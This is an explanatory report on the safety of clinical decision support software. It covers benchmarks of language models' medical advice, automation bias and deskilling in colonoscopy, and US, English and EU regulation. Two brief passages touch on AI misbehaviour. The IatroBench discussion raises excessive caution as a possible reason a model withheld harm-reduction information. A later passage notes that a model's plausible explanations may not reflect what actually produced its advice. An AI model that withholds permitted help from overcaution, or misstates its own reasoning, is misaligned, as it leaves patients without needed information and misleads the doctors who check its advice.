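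An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. To find it, someone had to compare the scores with a measure the software was not trained to predict. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, since it learned from billing codes instead of clinical signs of sepsis.

### Opioid alerts paid for by a drug company

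Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied patient record software with built-in alerts, admitted in 2020 to taking kickbacks (illegal payments) from a major opioid manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which are strong and addictive painkillers. It promoted the alert as a good investment for that reason. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped to design it.

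The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts meant to increase sales. It said drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts and the criteria for showing them, and had sometimes drafted the wording. Some alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion paid more than $26 million to resolve the criminal case and about $118.6 million to settle the civil claims. It admitted the opioid scheme, but the other deals remain allegations.

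MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports, based on court documents, that the system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. Nobody has published a count of the patients harmed, and a doctor who prescribed an opioid after an alert might have done so anyway. But if even one alert in 10,000 led to an opioid prescription the patient did not need, the alerts would have caused 23,000 unnecessary prescriptions.

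The safety methods in Fox and Thomson's proposal would not have stopped Practice Fusion's opioid alert. A HAZOP depends on a team that wants to find hazards, but the company intended the alert to increase opioid prescribing. Doctors could not easily have caught the problem either, because a paid alert can look just like one based on independent guidelines. The settlement required Practice Fusion to pay for an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it.

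### Language models and the test they did not take

The people who trained Watson could explain why they preferred a treatment. A language model composes its answer from patterns in its training text, so a particular recommendation may not come from any rule, study or doctor that a reviewer could check. Some medical products reduce this problem by searching guidelines and articles and basing their answers on the results.

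*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm these models' recommendations could do, whereas most tests have measured medical knowledge or diagnosis. The cases came from 100 questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients, with details changed to protect privacy. For each case, physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action the patient needed, and an error of commission if it recommended a harmful one. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

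The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models with the fewest severe errors, and o4 mini and GPT-4o mini had the most. Developers have since released much stronger models, which probably make severe errors less often.

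Wu and colleagues also scored a "model" that only offered reassurance. It made severe errors in about 29% of cases, a higher share than any real model. Doing better than this is a weak test, because these patients' doctors already thought specialist advice was needed. Even so, the worst real models made more severe errors in total, about 40 across the 100 cases compared with 29, because they made several in some cases.

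A better comparison is with doctors. Ten specialists in internal medicine answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. On a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points above the specialists and the weakest scored 19.2 below them. The study's 2026 revision tested 101 doctors with and without GPT-5.4. Their plans scored higher with its help, although many doctors barely used it and often left out its good suggestions.

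In one case from the revised study, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her lips had turned blue and her blood pressure had become unstable, but she wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall safety score in the first version of the study, recommended giving the next dose slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction and frequent checks. This plan was dangerous, but a family doctor might well accept it because it sounds careful and respects the patient's wishes. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and contacting her cancer doctor and an allergy specialist, and its answer was graded as having no errors.

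### Missing advice or strict marking?

Omissions made up half of the harmful errors in the first version and 76.6% of the severe ones. Wu and colleagues worry about omissions because an incomplete answer looks like a complete one.

The 76.6% figure partly reflects how the test works. Its lists contain so many necessary actions that 63.9% of severe errors would be omissions even if a program chose actions at random. Omissions made up a larger share of the real models' severe errors, but the models' tendency to omit is weaker than the 76.6% alone suggests.

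The marking was also strict. Another language model compared each answer with the physicians' list and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A specialist who writes "treat as pneumonia", however, expects the family doctor to know the rest. Even so, the model's marks agreed with physicians' marks as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both doctors and models may have left to someone else. Wu and colleagues accept that their rates measure performance on these cases, not how often patients come to harm.

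A model may also omit information because of how its developers trained it to handle a sensitive subject. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On nine scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Anthropic's Opus 0.7. Their averages were much closer on ten "golden hour" scenarios, at 0.7 and 0.5. Excessive caution could explain this pattern, but many of the scores are each based on a single answer, and the cause can't be determined from the scores.

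### Would a chatbot send you to hospital?

Members of the public also use language models, without a clinician to catch mistakes. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, judges how urgently somebody needs care. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways. In 51.6% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for American family doctors, reports that it recommended overly urgent care in 65% of the non-urgent cases, which could fill emergency departments with people who don't need them.

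The 51.6% figure comes from only four of the 60 descriptions, which Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) identify in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* as the only unambiguous emergencies. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Testing each in 16 variations produced 64 answers, 33 of which rated the urgency too low.

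The test was also more like an exam than a conversation, because ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested their own asthma case on several models, 25 times per model in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it answered in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

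This seems to suggest that ordinary conversation makes the models safe, but the researchers' second experiment contradicts that. They gave six models the original 60 descriptions in different formats. These are the results for the four emergencies:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers scored as too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam prompt | One letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
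| Message in a patient's own style | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as too low had recommended same-day care. The scale had no level for that, so the markers scored it as C, a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care if certain signs appeared. Same-day care is much safer than a two-day wait, but a patient with ketoacidosis who waits until evening could still become dangerously ill.

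Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the 51.6% figure is unreliable, but they did not test ChatGPT Health, so they did not show that it is safe. Their reanalysis found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of only one of the four emergencies in the basic version, but did much worse across all 16 versions. This suggests that extra details, such as those that make a problem seem less serious, could change its advice, and real patients routinely include such details.

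Real people also leave things out when they describe a medical problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked. The researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. All three models were already old when the results appeared. A stronger model might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the person typed.

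### One mistake, many patients

A mistake about a drug can harm more patients when it is in shared software than when one doctor makes it, because every hospital that uses the software may give the same bad advice to every similar patient.

Suppose doctors without software make the wrong treatment decision for 5,000 of 100,000 patients. If software is wrong for only 2,000 and doctors always follow it, 3,000 fewer patients get the wrong decision. But those 2,000 may all have the same kidney disease, for which the software is always wrong.

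The comparison changes when patients get a second opinion. If two doctors each make mistakes in 5% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong for 0.25% of patients, or 250. If both follow the same software, both will be wrong for all 2,000 patients it gets wrong. Hospitals rely on colleagues, pharmacists and nurses to catch errors, and this works less well if they all get their advice from the same program.

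Doctors' errors are correlated because doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. The MYCIN and Nairobi studies showed that unaided clinicians also often disagree or make mistakes. Rejecting software because its errors repeat would be a mistake if the alternative is a larger number of errors that nobody counts.

Repeated errors are also easier to correct. The supplier can fix a wrong rule for every patient with one update, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors takes years. But somebody has to notice the error first, which becomes harder once most doctors follow the same advice, because a wrong decision will look normal when colleagues make it too.

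Advice from a different source can restore some independence. Wu and colleagues had one language model review another's recommendations, much as Fox's Guardian agent was meant to do. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, which suggests that each company's models make some mistakes that the others don't. The benefit depended on a strong final reviewer, because a weak one could make a good answer worse.

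## Does relying on decision support weaken clinicians' skills?

Clinicians can catch a program's mistakes only if they can still judge a case without it. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. She shows automation bias if she misses a tumour because the software didn't mark it, when she would have found it alone. This can happen on her first day with the software, while her skill is intact. Researchers measure automation bias by comparing how readers do on the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice.

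A radiologist is deskilled if using decision support software makes her worse at reading mammograms without it. To show this, researchers must measure her unaided performance before she starts using the software and again afterwards. Ideally, they would also follow similar radiologists who never had the software, because performance can change for other reasons.

A trainee who has always had the software's marks may never learn to find tumours without them. She has no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers need to compare trainees taught with and without the software. The obstetrics opinion article *When technology advances faster than competence* (da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues, 2026) counts this "incomplete acquisition" as a form of deskilling. It describes a trainee who waits for the software's risk score before making her own judgement. It is better to distinguish failing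 to learn a skill from losing one, because an experienced doctor may recover a lost skill with some practice, while the trainee would have to learn it for the first time.

### What wrong advice does to a reader

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists thought these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

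| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm, because it is measured against results with right advice instead of with no advice. The advice was also wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers.

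In a smaller eye-tracking study, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had similarly reported in 2004 that readers using older detection software missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than readers working without it. The group's later analysis suggested that such software helped weaker readers with easy cancers and hindered the best readers with difficult ones.

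Decision support can improve cancer detection overall even if it causes automation bias. Suppose that using the software raises readers' detection rate by 10 percentage points (an invented figure) for cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points, as in the eye-tracking study, for cancers it misses. If the software misses 10% of cancers, overall detection rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 32, or 5.8 points. The benefit disappears only when the software misses about 24%. The higher detection rate with AI support in the MASAI trial therefore doesn't rule out automation bias among its radiologists.

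Advice from a language model may be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with access to a language model. For roughly half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the training did not fully protect them, though the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

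Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors either did not get its best advice or did not follow it. Doctors can misplace their trust in people as well as in computers. In another experiment, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

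### The Polish colonoscopy study

None of these experiments measured deskilling, because none followed readers' unaided performance over time. The best-known study to measure deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

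In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with 648 from the next three months, done on days when the software was off. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

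The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

The doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. But these averages imply only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

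Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspects over-reliance on AI (Fortune, 2025). The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used this kind of software. Such experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, so they may have lost attention more than knowledge. That loss might be easier to reverse.

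### Could something else explain the fall?

Between the two periods, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

Their adjustment for the reason for each colonoscopy was much cruder. It separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else, and the reason was unknown for 37% of patients. These gaps could matter a lot. In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues recorded polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. The recorded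 share of surveillance patients in Poland rose slightly, which should have raised detection, but the share among patients with no recorded reason is unknown.

Workload is another possible cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Hurried doctors may miss more adenomas, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. But the study covered only diagnostic colonoscopies, so if the doctors had previously done screening as well, their total workload rose by less than these figures suggest. The change in patients may matter more than the workload, because the extra patients from the waiting lists could have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

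The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Luck at two centres would not explain why the rate fell at all four. But the study had no comparison centres without AI, which would have gone through the same winter and the same suspension of screening. A similar fall at those centres would have shown that the software was not the cause.

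The results on days with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced, even though AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in randomised trials. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection with or without AI. Deskilling could too, if doctors had also become less attentive when the software was on.

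Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors who had grown used to the software may have done worse than usual on their unaided cases. This warning is useful, but it assumes the effect that the Polish study set out to test. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the paper, the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right, and asked for better trials.

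### Norway and Japan

Pedersen's trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
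| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. Most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement came from a change in how many colonoscopies each doctor did. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the mix of doctors in the last phase would have produced an overall detection rate of about 35.8%.

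The trial also does not rule out some deskilling. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 24% in the odds of detection, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

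The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. That would be of little help to a hospital that plans to keep the software and needs its doctors to cope when it fails.

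A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without, over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve on their unaided colonoscopies, and the others showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. It is reassuring up to a point, but Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, so a steady or rising detection rate could hide a harmful effect of the software.

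### Can the software teach?

Doctors in the Leeds abdominal pain trial became more accurate, but the gain faded when the feedback stopped. Their accuracy fell back towards its starting level but not below it, so this was not deskilling. It does suggest that such gains may depend on continuing feedback.

Some evidence suggests that trainees gain a lasting benefit from detection software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, retrospectively reviewed the independent work of six doctors and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with the software than for those who had trained conventionally. With so few doctors, one unusually talented trainee could account for the difference. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people who learn with software must end up worse without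 it.

The timing of the help may matter. The Leeds doctors committed to a diagnosis and later found out whether they were right. Detection software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so she may never find out whether she would have spotted it herself. A training program could hide the software's marks until the trainee had searched a recorded section of bowel, then show her what she had missed.

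Some software lets people do a task before they have learned to judge the result. In heart ultrasound, AI can guide operators with little training to a usable image. In the British Society of Echocardiography's position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) accept that this could widen access where specialists are scarce, but warn that these operators may not recognise a poor image or an important abnormality. The risk may be worth taking for a patient who would otherwise have no scan, provided that a fully trained person reviews the images.

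### Are some skills safe to lose?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to something else, such as making sure they have examined the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need if the tool is unavailable or misleading.

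Outages are the easier test of this argument. Suppose that software raises a doctor's detection rate by 8 points when it is on, and that her reliance on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. If the software is off 1% of the time, her average rate still rises by almost 8 points. The software would do net harm only if it were off more than half the time. Most colonoscopies can also be postponed for a day or two during an outage.

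A doctor treating a child with sepsis cannot wait for the dosing program to come back online, and an outage affects every patient in the hospital at once. The hospital with the faulty pharmacy database coped because its staff could still work out deliveries by hand. A yearly average is the wrong measure here because a rare failure could kill several people in one night.

A tool that slowly becomes less accurate is a harder test, because it remains available and nobody has a reason to stop trusting it. Suppose that detection software finds 90% of growths when it is new, but only 70% after the hospital changes its cameras. One group of doctors still searches well and finds 75% of whatever the software misses. Another has come to rely on the marks and finds only 30%. These invented figures give the following shares of growths found:

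| Doctors | New software | After the camera change |
|---|---|---|
| Still search well | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Rely on the marks | 93% | 79% |

With the same fault, the first group drops 5 points and the second drops 14. The second group is also less likely to notice the fault, because its doctors seldom spot a growth the software hasn't marked. When the Leeds program became less accurate in Scotland, the doctors' own accuracy held steady, which limited the harm and gave researchers something to compare the program with. If the doctors' accuracy had fallen too, the fault would have been harder to detect and more dangerous.

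A hospital can therefore let a skill fade if it can postpone the work during an outage and has another way to check the tool, such as regular tests on cases with known answers. Few hospitals could be confident of meeting both conditions for a task like diagnosing sepsis.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off" practice, in which doctors regularly work or do simulations without the software. They cite no trial of it, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it would prevent deskilling. After the software arrived, the doctors in that study did 648 of their 1,382 recorded colonoscopies (47%) without it. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, it did so despite far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. Practice may work better if doctors also learn what they missed, as the Leeds doctors did, but that needs testing.

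Another proposal is for doctors to record an opinion before they see the advice, as in the sepsis workflow that Jia and colleagues designed. This guards against automation bias and keeps doctors practising their own judgement. But it takes extra time, and a doctor who has recorded a wrong answer may be more reluctant to accept a correct suggestion. It would also be impractical during a live colonoscopy, where the marks appear as the camera moves. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers say that behavioural research suggests such techniques might help, but that few studies have measured their effect on outcomes that matter to patients.

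Training and explanations are easier to provide, but the evidence for them is mixed. Bennett and colleagues propose education in interpreting AI models, but the physicians in the trial with planted errors had taken a course on AI and still followed bad advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. These improved doctors' understanding or accuracy in 38 of the 53, but in 22, some styles of explanation added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Most of the 140 studies measured short-term performance on a task, so they provide little evidence about whether skills last.

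Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. These audits can show that a skill is declining, though they don't preserve it, and a hospital doesn't need a trial to justify them. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 and 34. Hospitals would therefore have to pool results across many doctors and start counting before they switch the software on.

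## What have the law and regulators required?

Clinicians have always been able to reject bad advice from decision support software. In the United States, this safeguard can exclude the software from the medical device rules. English standards require suppliers and hospitals to manage a system's hazards whether or not a clinician makes the final decision. European Union law treats most decision support as a medical device, and from 2028 it will add rules written for artificial intelligence.

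### From human intervention to the Cures Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a policy on medical software in 1987. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, the agency prepared a general statement in 1989 but later gave up because regulators thought software was becoming more complex too quickly for a single policy to be practical.

One idea that survived from this period was the FDA's exception for expert systems that involved "competent human intervention", meaning that a clinician could use her own judgement to check the output before it affected a patient. In 1997 several medical informatics societies similarly proposed that local committees oversee most clinical software, while the FDA concentrated on high-risk systems that gave clinicians little chance to intervene. A local committee would have been well placed to check a program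 like the Leeds system on its first 50 patients, but hospitals were free to ignore the proposal.

Congress put a version of the human check into law with the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on FDA's account on 13 December 2016. A piece of decision support is exempt from the device rules if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA's current explanation of them, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), runs as follows:

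1. The software does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment. A program that works out a potassium level from a laboratory instrument's electrical response fails, but one that reads the finished result passes.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA excludes software meant to replace or direct her judgement, and software that advises patients.
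4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

### A drug warning, a sepsis alert and a language model

| Criterion | Drug-interaction warning | Sepsis alert | Language model that advises doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes | Fails if it analyses repeated readings, such as hourly heart rates | Passes with written notes, fails with scans |
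| 2. Medical information | Passes | Fails if it analyses repeated readings | Depends on its sources |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Passes | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Passes if it offers options |
| 4. Independent review | Passes if it explains its basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what the doctor can check |

The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, along with the low-potassium warning for digoxin, so a supplier can sell them without first showing the FDA any evidence. The FDA recommends that software tell the user about missing data to meet the fourth criterion for exemption, which would help when a potassium result never reaches the record. But the guidance is not binding, and a supplier can decide for itself that its product is exempt.

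A program is a device, however, if it uses a patient's blood level of digoxin to judge whether she has been poisoned and recommends an antidote. This is because the advice is specific and the doctor has little time to check it.

The sepsis alert fails for similar reasons. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for industry, gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. It leaves some room for argument, because software isn't automatically a device if it is used in intensive care or makes a prediction about the next 24 hours. A supplier might claim that a sepsis score without an alarm leaves doctors time to think, but this seems weak for an illness in which early treatment can save lives.

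It is harder to tell whether language models are exempt. FDA staff said at the briefing that a model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice. A model can easily write a plausible explanation that may not reflect what produced its advice, but a doctor can check a guideline that it cites. Under the second criterion, the FDA still oversees software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to accepted sources. A product that searches guidelines and shows the relevant passages therefore has a better claim to exemption than one that answers from its training alone.

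Whether a product counts as a medical device also depends heavily on its intended use. A chatbot sold for general writing and research may not be one, even if doctors use it for diagnosis every day.

In an early draft of its guidance, the FDA said that users of exempt software should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the concern that increasingly opaque algorithms are eroding this exemption, because reviewers cannot meaningfully second-guess them. The criterion also does not test whether doctors actually review the recommendations. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests but has not specified which tests would be enough.

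### The 2026 revision

The FDA originally planned not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, such as software that gives advice on a non-serious illness, even if doctors could not check the basis for its advice. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the FDA's 2022 guidance made the limits of this policy much less clear. The firm suggested that worries about the accuracy of tools built into patient records might explain the change.

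The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This seems sensible, because under the older reading a supplier whose program had found the only suitable antibiotic had a reason to list worse ones alongside it.

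It is hard to decide when only one recommendation is appropriate. The guidance gives examples instead of a definition, and suppliers make the first judgement. Watson for Oncology learned its preferred treatments from one or two doctors for each cancer, so a treatment could look like the only reasonable choice just because nobody who disagreed had trained the system.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in how the FDA regulates digital health. Sheppard Mullin also reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The 29 January version of the decision support guidance still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

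The FDA can require clearance or approval before the sale of software that still counts as a device. Learned models raise a further problem because developers may want to retrain them later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes 2025 FDA guidance that lets manufacturers set out planned changes in advance, along with their methods for testing the changes and an assessment of the effects.

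### England's two safety standards

The English standards apply to health software generally, so a supplier cannot avoid them by showing that doctors can check its advice. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and their current versions to 2018. DCB0129 applies to suppliers, and DCB0160 to hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for the safety work.

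Two sets of documents are useful because suppliers and hospitals know different things. The supplier of a children's dosing program could identify the danger of a weight entered in pounds and add a blank unit field. Only the hospital would know that its emergency department still had a scale that displayed pounds. Under DCB0160, the hospital would add the scale to its own hazard log and decide what to do about it.

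The drug-interaction warning, exempt from the device rules in the United States, therefore needs a safety case in England. England's AI and Digital Regulations Service tells suppliers that meet ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, that they must also follow DCB0129 where it applies. But the standards do not require suppliers to wait for a regulator to approve the safety case. Its main readers are the organisations that buy the software, so they need enough expertise to recognise a poor safety case.

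Official descriptions of the standards' legal force differ. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required". The national review says that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. This duty is weaker, because an organisation must take the standards seriously but may depart from them for a good reason.

Parliament has since created stronger powers. A change that took effect in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions of the standards, but that future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

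NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. It started the review in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All 11 focus groups held before the consultation, which included manufacturers, wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Many participants wanted stricter requirements for high-risk products and more flexibility elsewhere, much as Fox and Thomson had proposed in 2002. The groups also identified AI and monitoring after installation as gaps.

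Frequent updates are another problem. The standards date from when suppliers usually designed, built and delivered a system in sequence. Many suppliers now change their software in short cycles, so a safety case can describe a version that hospitals no longer use.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. *Legal challenges for the implementation of advanced clinical digital decision support systems* (Mitchell and Ploem, 2018) explains that scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong decision could cause, and is greatest when the result could be death or a serious decline in health. The regulation has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's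 own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

Most decision support therefore needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. This also brings AI products under the strictest part of the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI device is automatically "high-risk" if the device rules require an outside assessment. The Act covers expert systems, not only learned models, in its new list of technologies for assessment bodies, so a modern MYCIN could fall under it too.

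The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the start date for uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. These uses include emergency patient triage, so a triage tool could face the duties eight months before most medical software.

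Products already on sale before the new duties apply have more time to comply. For example, a supplier that first sells a sepsis model in July 2028 can keep selling that design without meeting the duties until it makes a significant change. Products meant for public authorities, which may include those for many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The extra time spares suppliers from rebuilding every existing product at once, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements. An unchanged product can become less accurate in a new setting, as the Leeds program did in Scotland with the same probability table.

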